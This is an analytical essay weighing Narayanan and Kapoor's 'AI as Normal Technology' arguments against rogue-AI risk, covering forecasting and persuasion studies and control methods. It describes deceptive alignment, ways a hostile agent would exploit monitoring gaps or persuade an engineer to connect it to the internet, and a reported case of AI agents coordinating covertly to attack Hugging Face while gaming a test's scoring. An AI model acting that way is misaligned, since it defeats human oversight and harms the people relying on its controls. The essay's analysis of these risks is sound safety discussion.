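In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". OpenAI has since described it in terms very close to their own comparison between AI and people equipped with AI. Tiwari (2026) reports in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* that OpenAI's April 2026 policy report warned of systems that could outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI.

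That description is coherent once we know which AI the humans have. If they can use the superintelligence itself, it can hardly outperform them, because they could give its answer as their own. If they only have last year's model, the superintelligence might easily outperform them. A lot of the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics comes from leaving out this detail.

### From capability to power

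Capability is the range of tasks a system can do, while power also depends on what the system has access to. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model. One answers questions in a text window. The other can send emails, spend money from the company's bank account and change the software on its servers. The two copies are equally capable, but the second is far more powerful. An engineer could take away most of that power in a minute by cancelling its passwords, without changing the model.

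Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about advanced AI as a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Since they expect capability to keep growing, they see two places to break the chain. Many safety researchers think a sufficiently capable AI will gain power whatever anyone does, so they work on its aims, hoping that it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in that approach and want to stop capability from turning into dangerous power, using limits such as restricted access and monitoring. They argue in the guide that many of these limits are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

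People can limit an AI's access and also try to give it the right aims. If each measure fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail together only one time in a hundred. The AI Futures Project agrees that control belongs in a safety plan, especially in the early stages when AI is close to human level, but doubts that it would work against a much more capable AI.

Whether greater capability gives a model more power depends on the kind of capability. A model that gets better at proving theorems doesn't thereby gain access to anyone's bank account. But some capabilities are themselves ways of gaining access. A model that gets better at finding flaws in software also gets better at entering computers it has no permission to use. Here there is little distinction between capability and power, and a limit that worked against last year's model can fail against a newer one even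 if nobody has changed it.

People might also choose to give AI systems power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when a person must approve every action, the person usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They expect the market to help, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. This is a reasonable protection against unreliable systems, but not against a system that does its job well, because its owners will have good reason to give it more access.

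In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Yascha Mounk said that existing companies need a human to blame when things go wrong, but that companies built around AI from the start might replace much more human judgement. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a bigger transformation.

Scharfman discusses an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that the world's most powerful people aren't its smartest. She replies that powerful people hire the smart ones, including "all the physicists", so intelligence is necessary for power even if it isn't sufficient. In a way her reply helps Narayanan and Kapoor, since it describes less intelligent people directing more intelligent ones. But employers can misjudge the people they hire. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project,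 passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. He had permission to be there, so limits on access could do little about his aims.

### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in the book is that there is no reason to think AI acting alone, or in defiance of its creators, will be more capable than people acting with the help of AI. The essay contains a stronger version, that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. Neither text sets the reasoning out formally, but it seems to be this:

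1. People can always use AI.
2. People who use an AI do at least as well as that AI would alone, because they can always leave the work to it.
3. So AI alone never does better than people who use AI.

Scharfman rightly calls the claim "approximately true by construction", because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people who have AI. By the same reasoning, a tree shrew that employed Mozart would be at least as good a composer as Mozart, since it could always submit his work, but we would learn nothing about shrews from this.

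The argument has a more serious problem when the AI has gone rogue. Statement 2 compares people who use an AI with that same AI, but a rogue AI no longer works for people, so they have to use a different one, which might be weaker. An AI company's newest model is usually its strongest, and if that model goes rogue, the company has to rely on older ones.

Statement 2 also assumes that people know when to leave the work to the machine. If a diagnostic program is right more often than a doctor, a doctor who overrules it will make the team less accurate than the program alone. Even a doctor who always agrees with the program makes the team slower, because she takes time to read its advice.

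Finally, Scharfman points out that computers can hire people as well as other AIs. A conflict with a rogue AI could therefore have people and AI on both sides, and comparing people who have AI with AI alone wouldn't help us predict who would win. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI against other people than about machines acting by themselves, but their comparison doesn't address that danger either.

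### What happened in chess

Chess is the best-known case of people and computers working as a team, and Scharfman uses its history as a warning. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 computers at once and beat them all. Before Kasparov's 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue, Levy said he would stake his life on Kasparov winning 6–0. Kasparov won only 4–2, and he lost the rematch in 1997.

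Kasparov responded by promoting "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. Until at least 2017, he argued that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. That was true for a while. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), a history on a personal website, gives 1998 to about 2013 as the years when teams were strongest. Since about 2014, the computer has done better alone.

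Scharfman thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are repeating Kasparov's argument, this time about AI in general. They concede in the essay that a human teamed with a chess machine can now hardly do better than defer to it. They also differ from Levy, who thought computers would stay weak, because they expect AI to become very capable and think people can stay in control of it anyway.

Chess is a good illustration of capability without power. The best chess program is far better than any human player, but its owner can still switch it off. However, a chess program can't act outside the game, so we can learn little from it about an AI that can write software and send emails.

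Once people stop contributing, as happened in chess, "people with AI" means an AI acting on behalf of people. The comparison with a rogue AI then remains reassuring only if their AI keeps doing what they want, it is about as strong as the rogue AI or has some other advantage, and the team can act fast enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few tasks are like chess. They think the main human weakness is speed, which matters in chess but is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people control the overall system. This works for reactors partly because a reactor doesn't look for ways around the tools, as an AI trying to escape control might.

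Scharfman gives two examples that she says don't depend on speed. Humans had plateaued at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. In mathematics, AI systems have proved results that people had worked on for years. Both examples count against the idea that skilled people are usually close to the limit of what is possible.

But the earlier protein researchers were using software as well. With AlphaFold, people with a new tool overtook people with older ones, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to increase human power. They could also say that protein prediction, like chess, benefits from enormous amounts of calculation, but then "speed" would include so much that it would be hard to find an important task where it didn't matter.

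Noah Smith suggests a different limit in his newsletter Noahpinion. He argues that nobody can transform the world without understanding it, or understand it without measuring it, and that our ability to measure it is limited. This seems true, but the limit applies to people and AI alike, and one could still make better use of the available measurements than the other.

### An example where the answer flips

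Suppose a rogue AI can do 100 useful tasks a day. The defenders' AI is only 80% as productive, but they own more computers and can run five copies of it, which do 400 tasks a day. Their human staff do five more tasks, so the defenders lead by 405 to 100. The table shows what happens when one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change | Defenders' tasks per day | Rogue side's tasks per day |
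| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 405 | 100 |
| Each of the defenders' copies can do only 15 tasks | 80 | 100 |
| Staff must approve every action and have time for only 60 | 60 | 100 |
| The rogue AI copies itself onto four more computers | 405 | 500 |
| One of the defenders' five copies joins the rogue AI | 325 | 180 |
| Two of the five copies join it | 245 | 260 |

The five tasks that the staff do themselves never decide the outcome. The defenders' advantage comes from having five times as many computers, which is a good reason for optimism as long as people own nearly all of the world's computing power. For the same reason, an AI that could copy itself widely would be much more dangerous than one that couldn't.

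In the row about approval, the staff can either keep checking every action and fall behind, or stop checking and go back to 405 tasks a day. If they stop, they need to be confident that none of their copies will turn against them, so defenders who need more speed also need to trust their AI more.

Adding up the capabilities of the defenders' AIs also overstates their strength. Addition works for jobs that can be divided into separate parts, but five copies of a weak chess program don't play as well as a strong one. If a conflict depended on finding the single best plan, a better AI could beat any number of worse ones. However, the defenders can also act without AI, for example by cutting off a computer's power.

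### Whether the defenders' AI would be loyal

Lee says pessimists imagine a conflict between most AI systems and most humans, which he sees little reason to expect. If some systems go rogue, he says, people will probably have others to defend themselves with. A reader commented that this "good guy with an AI" argument was about as convincing as the one about a good guy with a gun.

The AI Futures Project thinks that defending against a superintelligence would be more like espionage than ordinary cybersecurity, because the AI systems that are supposed to protect people might have the wrong aims too. Ordinary cybersecurity relies on being able to trust some people and tools. Nobody worries that Gmail's spam filter is working against them, for example. Intelligence agencies can't assume this kind of trust. However good the CIA's computer security is, the agency still has to worry about whether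 its own employees are Russian spies.

The calculation about two safeguards assumes that they are independent. They aren't if people use AI to enforce the limits on other AIs and all of these systems have the same bad aims. Human traitors usually betray their country one at a time, but copies of a model have the same training, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. In the example, it would be more realistic for all five copies to change sides, or none.

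In one worrying case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). METR reported the following month that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorized, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 500 didn't join, but the journalist Ezra Klein pointed out that the agents never asked OpenAI's researchers whether they wanted this coordination (interview with Helen Toner, quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*). The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the communication and selflessness among the agents had greatly increased his worry that humans would lose a conflict with machines (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*).

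The incident is fairly good evidence against assuming that one AI will report another, but it doesn't show that AI systems will unite against people. These agents were taking a hacking test, so nobody had asked them to guard anything, and METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. People were also slow to trace the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

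Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because many of the defences they recommend have no aims and so don't need alignment. A password check can't be disloyal, though an attacker may find a way past it. Their argument requires a loyal AI only where simple tools can't keep up and people have to rely on an AI with broad abilities and access of its own. How often that will happen depends on the particular methods of control.

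### The authors' reply

Scott Alexander also argues, in the AI Futures Project's reply, that there is no fixed human level that limits AI. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled person in a city of a million. The fastest human runs at about 25 miles per hour, but that does not mean nothing can go faster. He adds that humans evolved on the African savanna, where they faced no particular pressure to be as good as possible at most modern tasks.

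In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say he has misunderstood them and that they never claimed biology fixes human ability. They ask whether he thinks they would expect a savanna-dweller who travelled to the present to predict elections. They think human ability comes from mastering tools, including AI, so it will keep improving. Advances in AI can therefore raise the performance of people with AI as well as that of AI alone.

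This is a fair answer to the point about evolution, but it doesn't address the possibility that people's AI will be weaker than the rogue AI or share its aims. It also makes the claim harder to test, because if human ability includes whatever people can do with AI, no achievement by an AI could show that AI had surpassed people.

In his July 2026 keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan said again that recursive self-improvement might change the picture. He ended the talk by describing a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, had already used this term in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that developers deliberately train AI to do research with people, which they consider safer and more achievable than AI that improves itself. If they are right, people will remain useful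 partners only if developers work to keep them involved. This is less reassuring than the book's position that people with AI will keep up as a matter of course.

Narayanan and Kapoor make one testable version of the claim. In the essay, they predict that trained people with only simple automated tools will roughly match AI at two important tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. The limit on tools means people can't match the AI by handing in its answer.

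## Predictions about forecasting and persuasion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They are most confident in these predictions when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that chance plays such a large role in both areas that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level.

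The authors set no date and don't define a meaningful lead. They admit it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as running out of patience with someone who won't be persuaded, or poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) Anyone judging the predictions therefore has to decide whether to count a lead that an AI gains by never getting tired.

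The predictions matter because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits to what AI can access. They write that controlling AI will be much easier if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded fear. If a company kept its AI on computers with no internet connection, an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would only need to persuade one engineer to connect it. An AI that foresaw events much better than everyone else could get rich by trading and use the money to hire people.

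### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. They take the probability a forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result and average over all the questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose a president wins re-election:

- A forecaster who gave her an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- A forecaster who gave her a 60% chance scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

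If she had lost, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Even a perfect forecaster can't average a score of zero. If an event has a 70% chance, the best forecast is 70%, and its average score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). A forecast of 80% would average 0.22. Good forecasters therefore differ by only hundredths of a point, and it takes many questions to tell which is better.

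### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters are the small group of people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to be much better at forecasting than everyone else. ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI. Around the end of 2025, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best AI, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress. The institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

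Scharfman wrote in 2026 that both of the essay's predictions were baseless and that events were already proving them false. On forecasting, she pointed out that AI had overtaken the general public and was about 20% behind the superforecasters. This was a good reason to expect the prediction to fail, but it didn't yet prove the prediction false, because AI was still behind the superforecasters.

AI caught up with superforecasters sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had projected. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the estimates of several language models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters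 were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, which is weaker support for parity. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

ForecastBench has dataset questions and market questions. Dataset questions come from databases of things like stock prices, economic statistics and political violence, and they suit AI because answering them mostly means looking up a lot of numbers. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard for these questions, which ranks an entry once at least 225 of its questions have resolved. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast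 on market questions too.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in disputing these results, but its objections are serious. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked mostly alone and rarely updated them. Newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically to compare them with the human forecasters, and it concedes that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams, so ForecastBench doesn't test its strongest form.

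The questions also go well beyond geopolitics. Good Judgment found two example market questions in the institute's footnotes, one on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

A further problem is that the AI systems see the current market price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it was nearly copying them. In *The copier line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus checked whether anyone on ForecastBench had done better than the market price. By 11 August 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median scored close to the price. A program that repeated the price would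 have done about as well as either, so their near-tie on these questions is little evidence of which has the better judgement.

### The Metaculus contests

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time on 5 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

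This is rapid progress, but luck could have played a large part in one contest with hundreds of entrants, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He explains that the AI systems have an advantage because they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

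Metaculus has also run contests between teams, which are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports four quarterly contests between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The score is zero if the teams are level and negative if the bots do worse.

| Quarter | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
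| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

Human forecasters beat the bots in every contest, and the gap was no smaller at the end than at the start, even though AI models improved a lot during that year. But the last of these contests ended in mid-2025, and the systems that did so well in 2026 are much newer.

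The forecasting prediction therefore still held in October 2026, but only just. The best AI systems had matched individual superforecasters but had not meaningfully outperformed them, and none of these contests compared the newest systems with a human team on geopolitical questions alone. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may provide a small test, since it publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, though its expert forecasts cover only six events.

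### How much room is left

The AI Futures Project sees no reason why limits on performance should be at the human level. It accepts that forecasting is a well-chosen example, because people are more plausibly near the limit there than in energy generation. But it argues that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. Since then, Tetlock has identified superforecasters, teams of superforecasters have done better than individuals, and Metaculus has found better ways of combining many people's forecasts. The group makes a similar argument about persuasion, asking whether someone who had seen only their own village could have imagined anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

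These improvements can be large. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Someone who looked only at ordinary forecasters would have set the limit of forecasting much too low.

There is also evidence that forecasting has little room left to improve. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander discusses a study in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. If crowds with money at stake can barely improve on a simple formula, perhaps nobody can do much better. Alexander thinks this may be right but leans about 70–30 against it.

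In September 2025, before AI reached parity on ForecastBench, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability keeps growing as people master new tools. This is true of forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentions only "simple automated tools", so gains from a chatbot probably don't count in its favour.

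An AI that only matched superforecasters would still be much cheaper and faster. A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is poor evidence of skill, because traders who lose don't make the news, but it illustrates why someone with a modest edge and a fast AI might not need to be much better than a superforecaster to make money.

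However, an AI that wants power needs to forecast what will happen if it does one thing instead of another, and most of these tests don't measure that. An AI could be excellent at predicting who will win an election and still be poor at working out how to change the result. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI did much worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought it worse than the top superforecasters.

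### The persuasion experiments

The evidence on persuasion is much worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

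The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. Each of their 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a big international contest, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive, and hired professional canvassers, who typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations behind them.

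| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they improved by only about one point, which could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

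The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

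This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider speed the main human weakness. But they also think speed is irrelevant to most tasks, and here it accounted for roughly all of the AI's lead. Nobody would make an AI slow down outside an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor could more fairly object that the humans had to type every message. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent people from submitting AI-generated text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people who could otherwise have pasted in prepared answers. Pasting from a file is a very simple form of tool use, and it might have closed some of the gap.

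The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This limits how much an AI could change public opinion with a single conversation. It offers less protection against an AI that persuades an engineer to share a password, because the engineer only has to stay persuaded for a few minutes.

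### Giving money to charity

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had discussed something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The difference between the two groups was 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). When the researchers offered people another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

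Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to this kind of test in advance. Their essay discusses an earlier study in which some people only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others had to give a £20 bonus to charity. They argue that people often give to charity voluntarily, so the study was weak evidence of whether AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

The objection applies at least as well to Hackenburg and colleagues' work. People give up nothing by changing their rating of a government policy and very little by donating part of a £1 bonus. Most people who donate don't feel that they have acted against their interests. The researchers acknowledge that AI's advantage might differ when the stakes are higher.

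Scharfman's examples are closer to what the prediction describes. She mentions suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots, and a man whose chatbot may have encouraged him to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. These cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to terrible decisions, but they don't show that it is better at this than a person. Cult leaders and abusive partners have also persuaded people to harm themselves. Her other example is a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, beat people in most one-to-one debates. This study has the same problem as Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments, because people lose nothing by agreeing with an argument.

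So no one has yet tested the persuasion prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. But their reason for it does not hold, at least for written conversations between strangers. An AI moved people's opinions 50% further than champion debaters did, which would have been impossible if expert persuaders were close to the limit that chance sets.

This result doesn't contradict the prediction, which covers only persuading people to act "against their own self-interest", but that qualification also makes the prediction less reassuring. Fraudsters usually take people's savings by convincing them that they are making a good investment, so the victims believe they are acting in their own interest. An AI trying to get an engineer to connect it to the internet could tell him that a customer urgently needed help, or that his boss had approved the connection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments,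 false claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

The prediction would be hard to test directly, because no ethics committee would let researchers try to talk people into ruining themselves. The best evidence may come from fraud investigators, if they can compare how much victims lose to scams run by AI and to those run by people.

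## Rogue AI, deception and human control

An AI that can outwit or persuade people is a threat in its own right only if it acts against them. Premise 5 is that it will do so because its aims won't match ours, and that nobody will be able to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that we can't count on giving a very capable machine the right aims, but they think people can control it anyway.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI misaligned if it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Nobody has to mean any harm. The system does what people designed or instructed it to do, but the design or instructions left out something they cared about.

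### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Somebody gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that it could make more if it had more money, factories and influence over people, and that it will make none if somebody switches it off. It gathers power until nobody can stop it, then uses everything to make paperclips, including what people need to stay alive. The goal is deliberately silly, but the argument works with almost any other, because power helps achieve nearly all goals.

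Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this ignores how organizations adopt technology, which is to let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at unimportant ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and people would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

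This is a good answer for systems that misunderstand people. If a robot takes its instructions disastrously literally on one errand in 100, the chance that it completes 500 errands without an incident is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so a company that tests it on minor jobs will almost certainly notice the problem.

The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so careful, and again cites Grok. Before the MechaHitler episode of July 2025, the chatbot's instructions had included avoiding political correctness, and the group says nobody had checked whether it would take this too literally. A chatbot that insults people is very different from an AI that runs factories, and the fault was immediately public. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on owners holding a system back after it misbehaves, and Grok was offline only briefly.

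The argument also doesn't address what worries many safety researchers. A language model can already explain why somebody who asks for paperclips doesn't want the whole planet turned into them. These researchers fear that training could produce a system that understands what people want but pursues something else. Common sense would help such a system do errands well, but it wouldn't stop the system from pursuing that other goal.

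Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some designs are prone to trouble, particularly those that use reinforcement learning to maximize a single score over a long period. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same spot, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. They expect agents like this to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is at least a partial counterexample. OpenAI's agents, which METR thought were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, were fixated on the score like the boat-racing agent, but they were competent enough to act on that fixation in the real world.

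### An AI that waits

The harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use, then does harm once it has enough power. Trying such a system out on minor jobs doesn't reveal the danger.

To see why, suppose a company tries out 100 systems. Sixty do what their owners want, 35 are like the literal-minded robot, and five are deceptive. After 500 errands each, the company will probably have got rid of all 35 literal-minded systems, leaving the 60 good ones and the five deceptive ones. The deceptive share has risen from 5% to about 8%, and the company now trusts all the remaining systems.

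Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and say that developers routinely test for it. They also think defenders have the advantage. Developers can examine a model's internals, which nobody can do with a human liar. They can use AI to detect deception, so progress in AI helps them too. And they can use several defences, many of them outside the model.

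Suppose a deceptive AI misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it. Whether testing can catch it then depends on how often it mistakes a test for real use. If it does so in one test in 100, then 500 tests will expose it more than 99% of the time. If it does so in only one in 10,000, they will expose it about 5% of the time. The developers could then run 50,000 tests, which is feasible with software but wouldn't be with a person. But they need tests that a very capable system can't tell from reality, and these get harder to write as systems become more capable. Deception is therefore an engineering problem for as long as testers can keep fooling the AI, and the essay doesn't explain why they will always be able to.

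Examining a model's internals has a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor say its usefulness depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Their claim is therefore partly a forecast that this research will succeed, and engineering problems can stay unsolved for decades.

They are much more pessimistic about alignment research. In a book passage that Understanding AI quotes, they call today's work on aligning a future superintelligent agent "inherently limited", because nobody can know which techniques will work until such an agent exists. That is reasonable, but nobody can test a monitoring system against that agent before it exists either.

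### Between approving everything and trusting the model

Narayanan and Kapoor say that discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is to have a person approve every action, and the other is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it. Most of the methods they recommend lie between the two.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay 1,000 invoices a day. Checking each one for a minute would take a person almost 17 hours, so the agent would save the company very little. If the company trusted the agent completely, it would discover mistakes only after the money had gone. The table shows what the company could do instead.

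| Control | How it works | For the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing | People test the system before they use it and at intervals afterwards | Accountants give it old invoices, including some forgeries, and count its mistakes |
| Monitoring | Software or staff watch for unusual behaviour as it happens | A clerk gets an alert about any payment to an unfamiliar account |
| Fail-safe | The system defaults to a safe state when something breaks | If the list of suppliers is unavailable, no payments go out |
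| Circuit breaker | Everything stops when some measure passes a limit | Payments stop if they exceed $200,000 in an hour |
| Least privilege | The system has only the access it needs for its task | The agent can pay listed suppliers but can't add new ones or see the payroll |
| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system does | Each payment waits for a day, and staff can cancel it |

If monitoring flags 2% of the invoices, a clerk can check them in 20 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and backups for critical components. They take three ideas from AI safety research: using one model to judge whether another's proposed action is safe, training systems to recognize when they should ask a person, and having simple, reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

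Engineers have relied on many of these methods for decades, which is a large part of their appeal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety research looks like a failure only to people who want a guarantee that superintelligence will share human values. They say the research has produced plenty of ideas for reducing accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that monitoring can handle accidents. If a company makes 1,000 payments a day, one in 1,000 is wrong, and monitoring catches nine out of ten errors, then about one bad payment gets through every ten days, which the company can tolerate. But this calculation holds only if the errors are random. An agent that was trying to steal would look for the kind of payment that the monitoring misses and use it every time. Controls that work very well against a careless system could therefore work poorly against a hostile one.

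### Control as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Most jobs before it were manual, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more people to work on specifying tasks, because it is surprisingly hard to say exactly what you want, for example when outsourcing software development.

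Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy, who studies truck drivers, on how much of the job isn't driving. Drivers inspect their trucks twice a day, keep food at the right temperature, make repairs, talk to customers and sometimes unload the freight. Levy thinks much of this will be harder to automate than highway driving. The example supports the idea that jobs survive automation, but only some of these tasks count as control, while others, such as unloading freight, are work that machines can't do yet.

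Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be constantly tempted to cut people out and let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish. They think the resulting risks will discourage this. They rely mostly on the market to punish badly controlled AI, but also on regulation that requires organizations to keep people in control.

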